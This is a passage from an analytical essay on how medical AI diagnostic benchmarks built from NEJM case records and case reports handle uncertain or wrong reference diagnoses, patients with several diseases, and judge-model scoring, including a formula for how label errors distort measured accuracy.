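It also means that the people who prepare a case usually know the final diagnosis. The opening section, which reads like raw data, is a long medical chart that somebody has cut down to a few pages, and knowing the disease makes some details look more relevant than others. For example, a doctor who still believed in porphyria might have left out the daughter's supplements, which a doctor writing up a case of lead poisoning would be unlikely to omit.

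*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced CPC-Bench, calls the records "highly curated and information dense". One of its tasks partly tests how much this choice of details helps the models. The researchers removed the normal findings that the presentation explicitly reported, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, and asked the models again. The share of cases in which a model's first choice was correct fell by only about 2 to 3% on average, so the normal findings that the writers chose to include help the models little. The choice of abnormal findings could matter much more, but this task did not test it.

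The writers may also shape the story in the hospital's favor. In *Structure and Meaning in the "Cabot Cases"*, Mattern read 100 recent records as literature and compared them with the case histories of the ancient physician Galen. She found that they portray Massachusetts General as a heroic institution that rescues patients from the incompetence of other hospitals. A story in which the hospital finally gets the answer right may leave out remaining doubts about the diagnosis, which an evaluator would most want to know about. Her finding doesn't show that any particular diagnosis is wrong.

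If the final diagnosis is correct, all of this mainly makes the case easier to diagnose than the original patient was. It does more harm if the final diagnosis is wrong, because the writers will have kept the details that fit the wrong disease, and a system that follows those details will be marked correct.

Since 2002 some discussants have known the final diagnosis in advance, so their success can't be used to judge how hard the case was. Buckley and colleagues excluded such records when they asked physicians to compare Dr. CaBot's written discussions with those of human experts. They started with the records published between 2023 and February 2025 and dropped nine they had used to develop the system. They also excluded any record that was mainly about treatment, or whose discussant had helped care for the patient, showed figures or tables during the discussion, or used information missing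 from the presentation. They took the 29 most recent of the remaining records, and physicians returned scores for 27.

Those exclusions make the comparison with human experts fairer, but none of them concerns how the final diagnosis was confirmed. They also don't apply to the 377 records that CPC-Bench uses to score diagnoses.

### A patient whose disease had no name

*Case 23-2010* (Dahl, Colvin and colleagues, 2010) describes a 49-year-old man with fluid around both kidneys. Seven years before admission, a routine test had shown that red cells made up too much of his blood, and doctors began removing blood regularly to lower the level. Ten months before admission, he became short of breath during exertion, and scans showed fluid around his lungs and cysts around his kidneys. Then he had sudden pain in his left side. The fluid around the left kidney had increased, doctors put in a drain,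 and his kidneys failed. The summary ends with the usual sentence about a diagnostic procedure.

This appears to be the record without a diagnosis that Proto mentions. The doctors could not find one disease that explained the patient's many findings. Readers later reported similar patients, and in August 2011 David Sykes, a haematologist at the hospital, and two colleagues named the condition in a letter to the journal, *The TEMPI syndrome*.

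TEMPI is an acronym of five features, listed in Kwok, Korde and Landgren's *Bortezomib to Treat the TEMPI Syndrome* (2012): telangiectasias (small widened blood vessels in the skin), erythrocytosis (too many red cells) with high levels of the hormone that stimulates red cell production, monoclonal gammopathy (an abnormal antibody made by a single family of plasma cells), perinephric fluid (fluid around the kidneys) and intrapulmonary shunting (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen). The first description was based on six patients. Mass General Brigham's *Down to a Science* says about 50 are now known worldwide.

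Accounts differ on who presented the original patient. Proto and the Russell Museum both name Sykes, but their wording is so similar that they are probably a single account. Sykes is not among the record's five authors (Hasan Bazari, Eyal Attar, Douglas Dahl, Raul Uppot and Robert Colvin), but the doctor who presents a case is not always an author. Areej El-Jawahri, for example, presents the case in Hochberg, Bierer and colleagues (2017), *Case 11-2017*, but is not listed as an author. Massachusetts General Hospital's *About David Sykes, MD, PhD* credits him with discovering and defining the syndrome in 2011, which doesn't establish whether he presented the patient. Either he presented the patient without becoming an author, or later writers conflated the 2010 conference with his 2011 letter.

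The record cannot have used the term "TEMPI syndrome" for the man's condition. If a benchmark included this case and the evaluator copied a description from the end of the record as the correct answer, such as a high red cell count with fluid around the kidneys, a system could match it by repeating the findings it had just read. A judge model comparing the two phrases might well mark "TEMPI syndrome" wrong, even though it is the best answer now available. If the copying rule found only the discussant's opinion, the score would measure agreement with a guess.

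An evaluator could replace the old answer with the new name, but the case might then test a current language model's recall of later papers, whereas the doctors of 2010 would have had to recognize a new syndrome. Leaving the case out is probably best for scoring, though it removes the kind of patient that a very good system might diagnose better than the doctors did.

The two main benchmarks score diagnoses only on later records. But Buckley and colleagues plan to release a public set of 100 diagnostic cases published between 2000 and 2025, and *Case 23-2010* falls within that period.

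PubMed, the main index of medical papers, classes the 2011 letter as a comment, meaning a piece that responds to an earlier article. Doctors can correct or dispute a case record in the same way, but nobody seems to keep a list of the records that have been corrected or disputed. An evaluator who copies the answer from the record itself will miss any correction the journal prints later.

### Matching an untested hypothesis

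The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is a US research programme for patients whose illness remains unexplained despite extensive tests. Buckley and colleagues gave Dr. CaBot doctors' referral letters to the network. Of 84 letters, they excluded 12 that were too short or had no diagnosis to score against. Of the other 72 patients, 26 had received a diagnosis through the network's clinical or research evaluation. For the remaining 46, the only diagnosis was one that the network's reviewers had suggested after reading the patient's records.

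A genetic counsellor compared Dr. CaBot's answers with the network's diagnosis or leading hypothesis:

| What Dr. CaBot did | Diagnosed after evaluation (26) | Suggested from records (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right broad category of disease | 16 (62%) | 34 (74%) |
| Named the specific diagnosis or gene | 13 (50%) | 33 (72%) |
| Named it as the first choice | 12 (46%) | 21 (46%) |

According to the abstract, the system "identified the working diagnosis" in 50 of 72 cases, which is the combined figure for the first row. For almost two-thirds of these patients, nobody had fully tested the working diagnosis.

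In the second row, Dr. CaBot scored 22 percentage points higher against the hypotheses than against the established diagnoses. With so few patients, that could be chance. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this unlikely would arise about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.08). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 45 percentage points. The gap disappears if only the first choice counts.

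If the gap is real, it has at least two possible explanations. One is that the reviewers and Dr. CaBot made the same mistakes. Both reasoned from written accounts of the same patients, without new tests, so misleading records could lead both to the same wrong diagnosis, which the scoring would count as a success. The other is that the 46 patients were easier to diagnose. A reviewer who can suggest a specific disease from the records alone has probably seen a recognisable pattern, while a patient who needed the network's own tests may have had an illness that could not be identified from a letter.

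The letters themselves may explain more than either. Buckley and colleagues also report results for 26 cases in which the letter did not mention the diagnosis, and Dr. CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene in only eight of them (31%). If those 26 belong to the same 72 patients, as the wording suggests, it succeeded in 38 of the other 46 (83%). That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that the system often picked a possibility that an earlier doctor had written down. Choosing correctly among the diagnoses suspected in a letter is useful, but it is easier than thinking of the disease unaided. Reviewers who read the same suspicions would also tend to choose the same diagnosis.

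Dr. CaBot matched 33 of the 46 hypotheses (72%) in the untested group, but this is weak evidence of how often it was right. Suppose 32 of the hypotheses are true and 14 are false. If its matches included all 14 false hypotheses, and it never listed the true disease for those patients, it was right about only 19 people, or 41%. If it matched all 32 true ones, it was right about at least 70%. Only testing the patients could distinguish these cases, so the result for the 26 evaluated patients is better evidence of diagnostic ability, despite the smaller number.

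### Panels of experts

When no test can settle a diagnosis, researchers often ask several specialists to agree on one. This protects against one of them overlooking something, but it cannot supply information that none of them has.

*The Role of a Multidisciplinary Team in the Diagnosis and Treatment* reports on a hospital team that discussed 131 patients with suspected tumours of bone or soft tissue. The team's diagnosis proved wrong in six (4.6%, 95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10%). The researchers calculate that about twice as many would have been wrong without the discussions. Diagnoses at other hospitals revealed four of the six errors. If other misdiagnosed patients never went to another hospital, or never reported back what it found, the true error rate is higher.

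Researchers often have no later result to check a panel against, so they compare the panel with itself. *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia* tested how well different doctors diagnosed 27 patients. It counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the one the team reached after discussing the case with the autopsy data. A doctor without lung training diagnosed 41% of the patients correctly, a lung specialist 74%, a radiologist 77% and a pathologist 93% (25 of 27). The three specialists together were correct for 96% (25 of 26), but this figure partly measures the team's agreement with itself. Most of their accuracy also seems to have come from the pathologist, who did nearly as well alone.

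A panel that reads a written file also depends on whoever wrote it. *Taking a closer look* describes a trial of a medical history app in German out-of-hours clinics. Its reference standard was a committee of three general practitioners, each with at least ten years' experience. Two of them first reviewed each case independently, without seeing the clinic doctor's diagnosis or treatment and without knowing whether the patient was in the group that tested the app. They also saw the patient's answers to a follow-up survey when these were available. These precautions stop the committee from simply copying the clinic doctor. But if the doctor had failed to examine the patient's abdomen, the file would contain no abdominal findings, and adding more committee members wouldn't supply them.

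Researchers' wording can hide how much a panel's answer is a judgment. The three experts on the panel for the skin study by Elmore's group met for six full days around a shared microscope to settle their differences. *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists' Viewing Patterns*, which reuses their work, defines "diagnostic error" as the divergence between a pathologist's diagnosis and the panel's. A pathologist who correctly diagnosed a lesion that the panel misjudged would therefore be counted as wrong. The same would be true of an AI system, and as it improved, a larger share of its recorded errors would actually be the panel's mistakes.

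### Benchmarks built from ordinary case reports

The Case Records are a small part of the published literature. Medical journals print many more short reports in which doctors describe an unusual patient of their own. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) builds a benchmark from such reports and takes those doctors' conclusion as the reference diagnosis.

Ordinary case reports are more numerous than published conferences, but they provide a weaker check on the diagnosis. In a conference, the discussant has no stake in the treating doctors' diagnosis, and somebody else presents the confirmed one. In an ordinary report, the doctors who made the diagnosis also choose which findings to include, argue for their conclusion and write the title. Journal reviewers can object to the argument, but they normally see only the manuscript. An unusual diagnosis is also the reason for writing the report, so the doctors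 have some motive to prefer it to a common one.

Many of these reports contain decisive evidence, such as a biopsy or a culture, and their diagnoses are about as reliable as those in the Case Records. In others, the diagnosis depends on how well the patient fits a description. Kwok and colleagues reported on a 56-year-old woman who had had too many red blood cells for ten years. Her doctors had removed her womb while looking for a tumour that might be the cause, but they found none and she did not improve. Kwok and colleagues concluded that she had TEMPI syndrome, in a report published nine months after the letter that named it. They treated her with bortezomib, a drug that attacks plasma cells, and after four cycles she no longer needed regular blood removal.

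The case of the woman diagnosed with TEMPI syndrome is a good argument for naming a disease, because the name led to a treatment, but her diagnosis is less certain as ground truth. Her doctors made it by comparing her with a description based on six patients. Her bone marrow also showed changes consistent with smouldering myeloma, and bortezomib is a myeloma drug, so her improvement on it doesn't prove that TEMPI syndrome is a separate disease. A benchmark built from the report would record "TEMPI syndrome" and would probably mark "smouldering myeloma" as wrong, although her doctors had found evidence of that too.

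Some reports never reach a single diagnosis. Khan and Sykes (2014), in *Case report*, described a 37-year-old man with three features of TEMPI syndrome and also polycythaemia vera, a bone marrow disease that raises the red cell count by itself. Their title lists the findings without naming a disease that unites them. To use this report, an evaluator would have to pick one item from the list or decide whether the man had the syndrome, a specialist judgment the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary.

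Reducing a conclusion to a short label also leaves out the authors' doubts. Attou and colleagues were not certain about the liquorice in their patient's drink, but a benchmark would store "liquorice intoxication" the same way as a diagnosis based on a measured poison. Evaluators could keep more of the original information by recording which test settled each diagnosis and whether the authors called it confirmed, probable or suspected, and could then score systems separately on each group. A system that did well only on the suspected diagnoses would be agreeing with doctors where they had the least evidence.

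## Records with several diagnoses and how they are scored

Khan and Sykes's patient is one of many with more than one diagnosis. In 1982 the builders of an early diagnostic program counted every confirmed major diagnosis in such a patient's record. Today's benchmarks score against a single final diagnosis, so a system that finds a patient's second disease may gain nothing, or may even lose credit for finding the first.

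### Complications, causes, coincidences and incidental findings

One disease often causes another problem. Giant-cell arteritis, for instance, can cause sudden blindness. An answer that names the arteritis but not the blindness leaves out little, because any doctor who treats the arteritis will also monitor the patient's vision.

Some final diagnoses name both an underlying disease and the emergency it caused. Nori and colleagues quote one from their benchmark, "Neonatal hypoglycaemia due to a biologically active teratoma", in which a tumour had lowered a newborn's blood sugar. "Low blood sugar" alone would be a poor answer, because a simple blood test can show that and it misses the tumour. But the underlying disease isn't always the more important one to name, as the case of the girl with leukaemia in the Brazilian autopsy study showed.

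Two diseases can also be independent, meaning that having one makes the other no more likely. Independence can be hard to establish. LITFL's *Hickam's Dictum*, an entry on a medical education website, gives lung cancer and asbestosis (lung scarring from asbestos) as independent causes of a patient's lung symptoms. But asbestos also causes lung cancer, so a patient with one disease is more likely to have the other.

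An incidental finding is one that doctors discover by accident and that causes no symptoms. Nori and colleagues reprint part of a test run on Case 18-2025, about a 63-year-old woman who was short of breath. Scans showed thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta, cysts in her liver, and a benign growth in her womb. The cysts and the growth were almost certainly unrelated to her breathlessness, so a final diagnosis can reasonably omit them.

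Aberegg, Poole and Locke (2024), in *Hickam's Dictum*, analysed how often these combinations occur. They group complications with underlying causes and add a separate category for diseases the patient already had, such as the old syphilis in the man with mpox. MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge* summarises their results.

### Occam's razor and Hickam's dictum

Doctors learn to look for one disease that explains all of a patient's findings before they consider two, a preference they call Occam's razor. The usual reply is Hickam's dictum, which Aberegg and colleagues quote as "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases". The earliest printed use of that name known to LITFL is in a 1998 editorial in a radiology journal.

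Probability only sometimes supports Occam's razor. Suppose a disease that affects one person in 100,000 could explain all of a patient's findings, but so could two common diseases together, one affecting one person in 50 and the other one in 100. If the common diseases are independent, one person in 5,000 has both, so the pair is twenty times as likely as the rare disease, before considering how well each explanation fits. If each of the two affected only one person in 1,000, one person in a million would have both, and the single disease would be ten times as likely. Case records include many rare diseases, so the razor is less obviously right for them than it seems.

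Blaser, Schaye and colleagues, in *Hickam's dictum, Occam's razor, and Crabtree's bludgeon*, take the dictum to mean that several diseases are more likely than one. Published cases don't support this stronger version. Aberegg and colleagues began with articles that invoked Hickam's dictum or reported exceptions to Occam's razor, where one would expect coincidences. Even there, 40% of the multiple diagnoses were causally linked, and in almost a third of the instances one of the diseases was already in the patient's history. According to a research summary on the press-release service Newswise, independent diseases that each caused symptoms were "a rare minority".

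The researchers then read 220 Case Records and clinical problem-solving reports that NEJM published between 2017 and 2023, and every one had a unifying final diagnosis. If those reports are typical, fewer than about 1.4% of such cases lack one (the upper 95% limit when none of 220 does).

As MDedge points out, a unifying diagnosis can include more than one disease. One disease may cause a second, which then causes the symptoms. A record can therefore satisfy Occam's razor and still end with two or three diagnoses.

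The figure of zero in 220 also reflects the editors' preference for cases with a solution. In general practice, by contrast, *Comorbidity in primary care* examined diagnoses that occurred together in three populations and concluded that most of the associations were not causal. Doctors may also miss a second, unrelated disease. *Sensitivity for multimorbidity* showed physicians filmed cases played by actors and found that two diseases were harder to detect the less related they were. MDedge cites a finding that older patients with a chronic illness were 30 to 60% less likely to be treated for an unrelated disease than similar patients without the illness.

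Unrelated second diseases seem to be rare in the final diagnoses of case records, but they are probably more common in the patients themselves. Autopsies have found enough unsuspected disease to make this plausible.

### A test that counted every diagnosis

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers developed INTERNIST-I at the University of Pittsburgh as a program for diagnosing problems across internal medicine. Its profiles of more than 500 diseases took about fifteen person-years to write. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reported a test of the program that is still unusual for how it treated patients with several diseases.

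The program gave every candidate disease a score. It added points for a finding based on how strongly the finding suggested the disease, up to 80 for one that occurs in no other disease. It subtracted up to 30 points for an expected finding the patient lacked, and up to 40 for an important finding the disease could not explain.

The program then treated two high-scoring diseases as competitors if one explained every finding that the other did, and as possibly both present if each explained something the other could not. When the leading disease had no competitor, or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, the program accepted it, set aside the findings it explained, and started again on the rest. It therefore applied Occam's razor to each group of findings but allowed several diagnoses overall, consistent with Hickam's dictum.

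For the test, Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 Case Records from 1969 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base. They defined a major diagnosis as one central to the patient's problem, and counted a disease as minor if it was less relevant, only partly described, or already treated and resolved. The 19 records contained 43 major diagnoses, an average of 2.3 each. The average for all 42 was probably higher, because a record with more diagnoses was more likely to include one missing from the knowledge base.

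The program received only the findings that the discussant had seen. Miller and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if the pathologists had confirmed it or everyone agreed that the patient had the syndrome. A "definitive" diagnosis was a firm statement, while a "tentative" one was the top item on an unresolved list. A correct diagnosis ranked second on that list received no credit.

| | INTERNIST-I | Treating doctors | Discussants |
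|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses offered, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnoses offered, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Share of the 43 diagnoses found | 58% | 65% | 81% |
| Share of diagnoses offered that were correct | 69% | 68% | 73% |

The discussants found many more of the patients' diseases than the program or the treating doctors did. But the discussants and the treating doctors each named 13 diseases that the patients didn't have, and the program named 11. Scoring only one answer per record would have hidden this. With only 43 diagnoses, the gap between the program and the treating doctors could easily be chance.

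The program's most common error, which occurred six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In Case 17-1969, it had accepted a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium, but it could not do so once it had marked the finding as explained. Doctors can make the same mistake when they stop looking after the first good diagnosis.

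Counting diagnoses is fairer to patients with several diseases, but someone has to judge which diagnoses are major or minor and whether a disease and its complication count as one item or two.

### How current benchmarks score an answer

CPC-Bench copies its reference diagnosis from the last section with "diagnosis" in it, which for Case 36-2008 would be giant-cell arteritis alone. The tested system reads the presentation and returns a ranked list of ten diseases. A judge model, GPT-4.1, then checks whether the final diagnosis is on the list and at what rank. Buckley and colleagues refer throughout their main paper to one final diagnosis per record and give no rule for a record with two.

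A ranked list is also an awkward way to describe a patient with two diseases, because its entries are alternatives. If a system lists tuberculosis first and arteritis second, the list doesn't show whether the system's diagnosis is both diseases or only one of them. Dr. CaBot's answers go through another step, in which a second language model extracts up to ten diagnoses from the essay Dr. CaBot writes. If the essay's diagnosis is "arteritis with tuberculosis", the second model could extract it as one entry or two.

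In the researchers' other test, on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, genetic counsellors handled this problem. When a patient had received more than one diagnosis, the counsellors could discuss how to score the answer until they agreed.

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark requires one final answer instead of a list. OpenAI's o3, which has access to the whole case file, compares that answer with the reference diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5 using a rubric that physicians wrote.

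| Score | What the answer gets right or wrong | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it, with no unrelated or incorrect additions | Correct |
| 4 | Core disease right, but a secondary detail or component is missing or slightly wrong; treatment would hardly change | Correct |
| 3 | Right general category with a major error, or a correct diagnosis with an unrelated one beside it | Incorrect |
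| 2 | Only superficial features in common, such as a symptom without its cause | Incorrect |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Incorrect |

The choice between a score of 4 and a score of 3 depends on whether the mistake would change the patient's care. This rule works well when the diagnoses are an underlying disease and its consequence. For the newborn with the tumour, "teratoma" would probably score 4 and "neonatal hypoglycaemia" would score 2.

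Several earlier studies used the Bond score, which comes from *Differential diagnosis generators*, a 2012 comparison of diagnostic programs by William Bond and colleagues. It rates a list of diagnoses by its closest entry. A list gets 5 if it contains the actual diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing is close (no list gets a 1). Unlike a yes-or-no score, it gives partial credit for near misses. But it still assumes that each case has one correct diagnosis, and wrong entries don't lower the score.

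### One record, four answers

In an invented example, a record ends in two independent diseases, giant-cell arteritis (A) and tuberculosis of the lungs (B). Steroids, the treatment for arteritis, can make untreated tuberculosis worse, so a doctor needs to know about both. Four systems return "A", "B", "A and B", and "A and C", where C is multiple sclerosis, which the patient doesn't have.

| Answer | Miller and colleagues' count | CPC-Bench, if one disease is enough | CPC-Bench, if the judge wants both | Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark | Bond score |
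|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 2 found | Correct | Incorrect | Probably 3, incorrect | 5, or 4 if the target is both |
| B | 1 of 2 found | Correct | Incorrect | Probably 3, incorrect | 5, or 4 if the target is both |
| A and B | 2 of 2 found | Correct | Correct | 5, correct | 5 |
| A and C | 1 of 2 found, 1 wrong | Correct | Incorrect | 3 at best, incorrect | 5, or 4 if the target is both |

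The lenient reading of CPC-Bench gives all four systems the same mark. The system that found both diseases gets no extra credit for the second, and the system that wrongly added multiple sclerosis loses no credit. The strict reading and the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark both score the complete answer above the other three, which they treat alike. Only the 1982 count distinguishes between the complete answer, the incomplete ones and the one with a false addition. The entries marked "probably" are uncertain because the rubric doesn't cover an answer that omits an independent disease. A judge might treat tuberculosis as a missing "component" and award 4, although the instruction about treatment suggests 3.

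If B were instead a complication of A, such as loss of sight from the arteritis, the answer "A" would probably score 4 in the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark and count as correct. The answer "B" alone would score 2, because it would look like a symptom without its cause.

Now suppose the patient has both diseases but the record's final diagnosis is only arteritis, because the doctors missed the tuberculosis or the editors left it out. In the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, a system that answers arteritis alone scores 5. A system that answers both scores 3, because the rubric treats tuberculosis as an unrelated diagnosis added to a correct one, so the system with the more complete diagnosis fails the case. In CPC-Bench, that system keeps its point for arteritis and gets nothing for tuberculosis. Even the 1982 method would count tuberculosis as an error if nobody had confirmed it, though a record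 that ended in an autopsy was more likely to include it.

This can reward a system for leaving out a second disease that the patient probably has. Suppose a system is sure of A and gives an 80% chance that the patient also has B, and that records list such a disease in the final diagnosis only 30% of the time when it is present. The chance that the reference diagnosis includes B is then 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Answering "A and B" would pass in 24% of such cases and answering "A" in 76%. The numbers are invented, but under this rubric a system always maximizes its expected score by mentioning an independent second disease only if the record is more likely than not to list it. A good doctor would mention the disease at a much lower probability.

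How often this affects real scores is unclear. If NEJM records nearly always have a unifying diagnosis, few final diagnoses will contain two independent diseases, and most scoring problems will come from causal chains and unlisted diseases. *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?* gives some idea of the effect in other records. It evaluated Ada DX, a program for rare diseases, which made the right suggestion in 83 of 93 cases. Seven of the ten failures involved patients with several diseases, and in three of those seven the program named some but not all of the confirmed diseases. Full credit for those three would have raised its accuracy from 89% to 92%.

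### How reliably the judge models apply the rules

Buckley and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on 1,467 lists that three physicians had scored in earlier studies. It agreed with the physicians on 86% of the lists. They report an F1 score of 89%, which combines the share of correct lists that the judge accepted with the share of accepted lists that were correct.

If F1 refers to the lists that contained the right diagnosis, these two figures imply that the judge and the physicians agreed that about 57% of lists contained it and about 29% did not. They disagreed on the remaining 14%, but neither figure shows in which direction. If the judge passed every disputed list, it passed 71% of all lists while the physicians passed 57%. If it failed every disputed list, those percentages would be reversed. If it passed half of them, the disagreements would cancel out in the total. With a judge that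 is 86% accurate, the benchmark score could therefore be about right or off by up to 14 percentage points in either direction. Some of the disagreements may also be the physicians' mistakes, because two physicians marking the same list would not always agree either.

Nori and colleagues ran a smaller check in which their in-house physicians graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate AI configuration and 56 from human doctors, one of each for every case in the held-out test set. When the physicians' and the judge's scores were reduced to yes or no, kappa was 0.70 for the AI's answers and 0.87 for the human ones. The physicians and the judge disagreed on five of the 112 answers (4.5%, 95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10%), and in four of those the physicians thought the judge was too strict.

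The AI's lower kappa looks worse than it is because most of its answers were right, which made chance agreement high. If the two markers each passed 85% of 56 answers and disagreed about four, they would agree on 93% of the answers, but kappa would be only 0.72.

These checks show that the judges usually mark as physicians do, but not that they do so for patients with several diseases, because neither paper reports agreement separately for those records. Suppose that 5% of records end in two independent diseases, and that the judge disagrees with physicians on all of those but agrees on 90% of the others. Overall agreement would still be 85.5%, about what Buckley and colleagues measured. Even perfect agreement, a kappa of 1, wouldn't make the scoring rule a good one, because physicians and a judge who both follow the rubric will both fail the system that correctly added tuberculosis.

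The results may not carry over to other systems, either. Nori and colleagues' best configuration ran on o3, which also served as the judge, and a model might be more lenient towards answers phrased like its own. Their check gives little sign of this, since most of the judge's mistakes were too strict, but it covered only one AI configuration. Newer systems may write longer answers that hedge or name several conditions, and the judge would then have to decide what counts as an unrelated addition. To test this directly, researchers could collect the records that end in more than one disease, write complete, partial and padded answers to each, and have physicians and the judge score them separately.

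## How wrong reference diagnoses change a measured accuracy

Some reference diagnoses are wrong about the patient, so even a judge model that compares answers with them perfectly can score an answer incorrectly. It would mark a system wrong for naming the true disease and right for repeating the doctors' mistake.

### A formula for measured accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 records, and 50 of them (5%) have the wrong reference diagnosis. A system correctly diagnoses 90% of the other 950, so 855 of its answers are marked correct. If it never gives the same wrong diagnosis as the reference on the remaining 50, it scores 85.5%. If it does so on 60% of them, another 30 answers are marked correct, and it scores 88.5%.

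Let e be the share of reference diagnoses that are wrong, a the system's accuracy on the correctly labelled records, and c the chance that it repeats a wrong reference diagnosis. The measured accuracy m is then

m = a(1 − e) + ce.

The two scores above come from a = 0.90 and e = 0.05, with c = 0 or c = 0.6. Both are below 90%, because label errors push the score above a only when c is larger than a.

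A patient would care about a slightly different number, the share of all 1,000 people whom the system diagnoses correctly, including the 50 whom the doctors got wrong. If the system finds the true disease in a share r of those 50, its true accuracy is t = a(1 − e) + re. Subtracting this from the formula for m gives

m − t = e(c − r).

The score is therefore too high for a system that repeats the doctors' mistakes more often than it corrects them, and too low for one that does the opposite. Since c and r both lie between 0 and 1, the score cannot differ from the true accuracy by more than e. If 5% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, a system that scores 85% correctly diagnoses between 80% and 90% of the patients.

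Wrong reference diagnoses can reverse the ranking of two systems. If 5% of them are wrong, a system that diagnoses every patient correctly scores 95%, while one that always gives the recorded diagnosis scores 100%.

Less extreme systems can swap ranks too. Suppose one system has a = 0.92 and repeats 10% of the wrong reference diagnoses, while another has a = 0.90 and repeats 60%. The better system scores 87.9% and the worse one 88.5%. If both repeated the wrong diagnoses equally often, the better system would stay ahead, and its lead would shrink from 2 points to 1.9. Wrong reference diagnoses can therefore reverse a ranking when the worse system repeats them much more often than the better one.

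### Why a system would repeat the doctors' mistakes

Doctors usually have a reason for a wrong diagnosis, and the reason is often in the case presentation, so a system that reads the presentation can make the same error. This raises c, which would be close to zero if label errors were random slips such as typing mistakes. For example, if nobody had measured the lead in the woman whom doctors first treated for porphyria, her record could have ended in "acute intermittent porphyria", and a system that read the same findings would probably have given the same answer.

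Language models also learned much of their medicine from what doctors wrote. If textbooks make a test sound more specific than it is, doctors and models will both trust it too much. Doctors' habits are in the text too, such as preferring one disease that explains everything, so a model may overlook the same second disease that the doctors overlooked. Buckley and colleagues designed Dr. CaBot to retrieve the discussions from two similar Case Records before it answers and to imitate their style. It never retrieves the record under test, but it could still pick up the discussants' habits of reasoning.

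There is some evidence that models and doctors suggest the same diseases. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 Case Records. When the models were given only the case, their list shared at least three diagnoses with an expert clinician's list in 65.8% of runs. Much of that overlap only reflects competence, because any sensible list for a given patient will include certain diseases.

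The researchers then showed the models the reasoning of a clinician who had not thought of the true diagnosis. The share of lists that contained the true diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models therefore seem fairly resistant to a colleague's bad argument. This result may not apply to records with a wrong final diagnosis, because the facts of the case in this experiment still pointed to the true disease, while the facts that the writers of such a record kept may point to the wrong one.

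Models follow those facts closely. Buckley and colleagues gave o3 the presentations one event at a time. Its list of diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 27% of cases after the first event, and that share had risen by 28 percentage points by the fifth.

A model's mistakes also tend to be stable. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, repeatedly gave an older Anthropic model the same 20 multiple-choice NEJM cases. The model got nine cases right every time and ten wrong every time. It did better on the cases that more than a quarter of the journal's readers had solved. Humans and the model evidently found some of the same cases hard, although this doesn't prove that they chose the same wrong answers.

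Memorisation would make c equal to 1, because a model that has memorised a record repeats its diagnosis even when that diagnosis is wrong. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may include some of the records and their answers. They found similar performance on newer cases, which suggests that memorisation does not explain the scores. But their newest record dates from February 2025, and models released in 2026 have probably trained on later text.

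Other label errors should be hard for the system to repeat. If a pathologist misreads a slide that the system never sees, nothing in the presentation would necessarily lead the system to the same mistake, unless the patient's story swayed the pathologist. So c probably varies a good deal with how the doctors settled the diagnosis. Its average seems more likely to be somewhere in the middle than at either extreme, but to measure it, researchers would first have to find a fair number of wrong final diagnoses.

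### The effect grows as systems improve

Wrong reference diagnoses account for a larger share of a system's recorded errors as the system gets more accurate. The table covers 1,000 reference diagnoses, assuming that 5% are wrong and that the system repeats a fifth of the wrong ones.

| Accuracy on correctly labelled records | Score | Answers marked wrong | Of these, marked against a wrong reference |
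|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.0% | 420 | 40 (10%) |
| 90% | 86.5% | 135 | 40 (30%) |
| 98% | 94.1% | 59 | 40 (68%) |

A researcher who studies the last system's "mistakes" would mostly be studying records with a wrong reference diagnosis. In some of those 40 records the system will have diagnosed the patient correctly, and in others it will have made a different mistake from the doctors.

When some reference diagnoses are wrong, a score too close to 100% is a bad sign. If 5% are wrong, a system that gives one answer per case can score above 95% only by repeating some of the wrong diagnoses. A score of 97% would mean that it repeated at least two-fifths of them.

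The score can fall while the system improves. Suppose a system is right on 95% of the correctly labelled records (a = 0.95), repeats 60% of the doctors' mistakes and corrects 20% of them. It scores 93.3% and is right about 91.3% of the patients. A later version is no better on the correctly labelled records, but it repeats only 20% of the doctors' mistakes and corrects 70%. It is right about 93.8% of the patients, but its score drops to 91.3%. A system weaker than the specialists would rarely correct them, so this effect matters little until systems reach their level.

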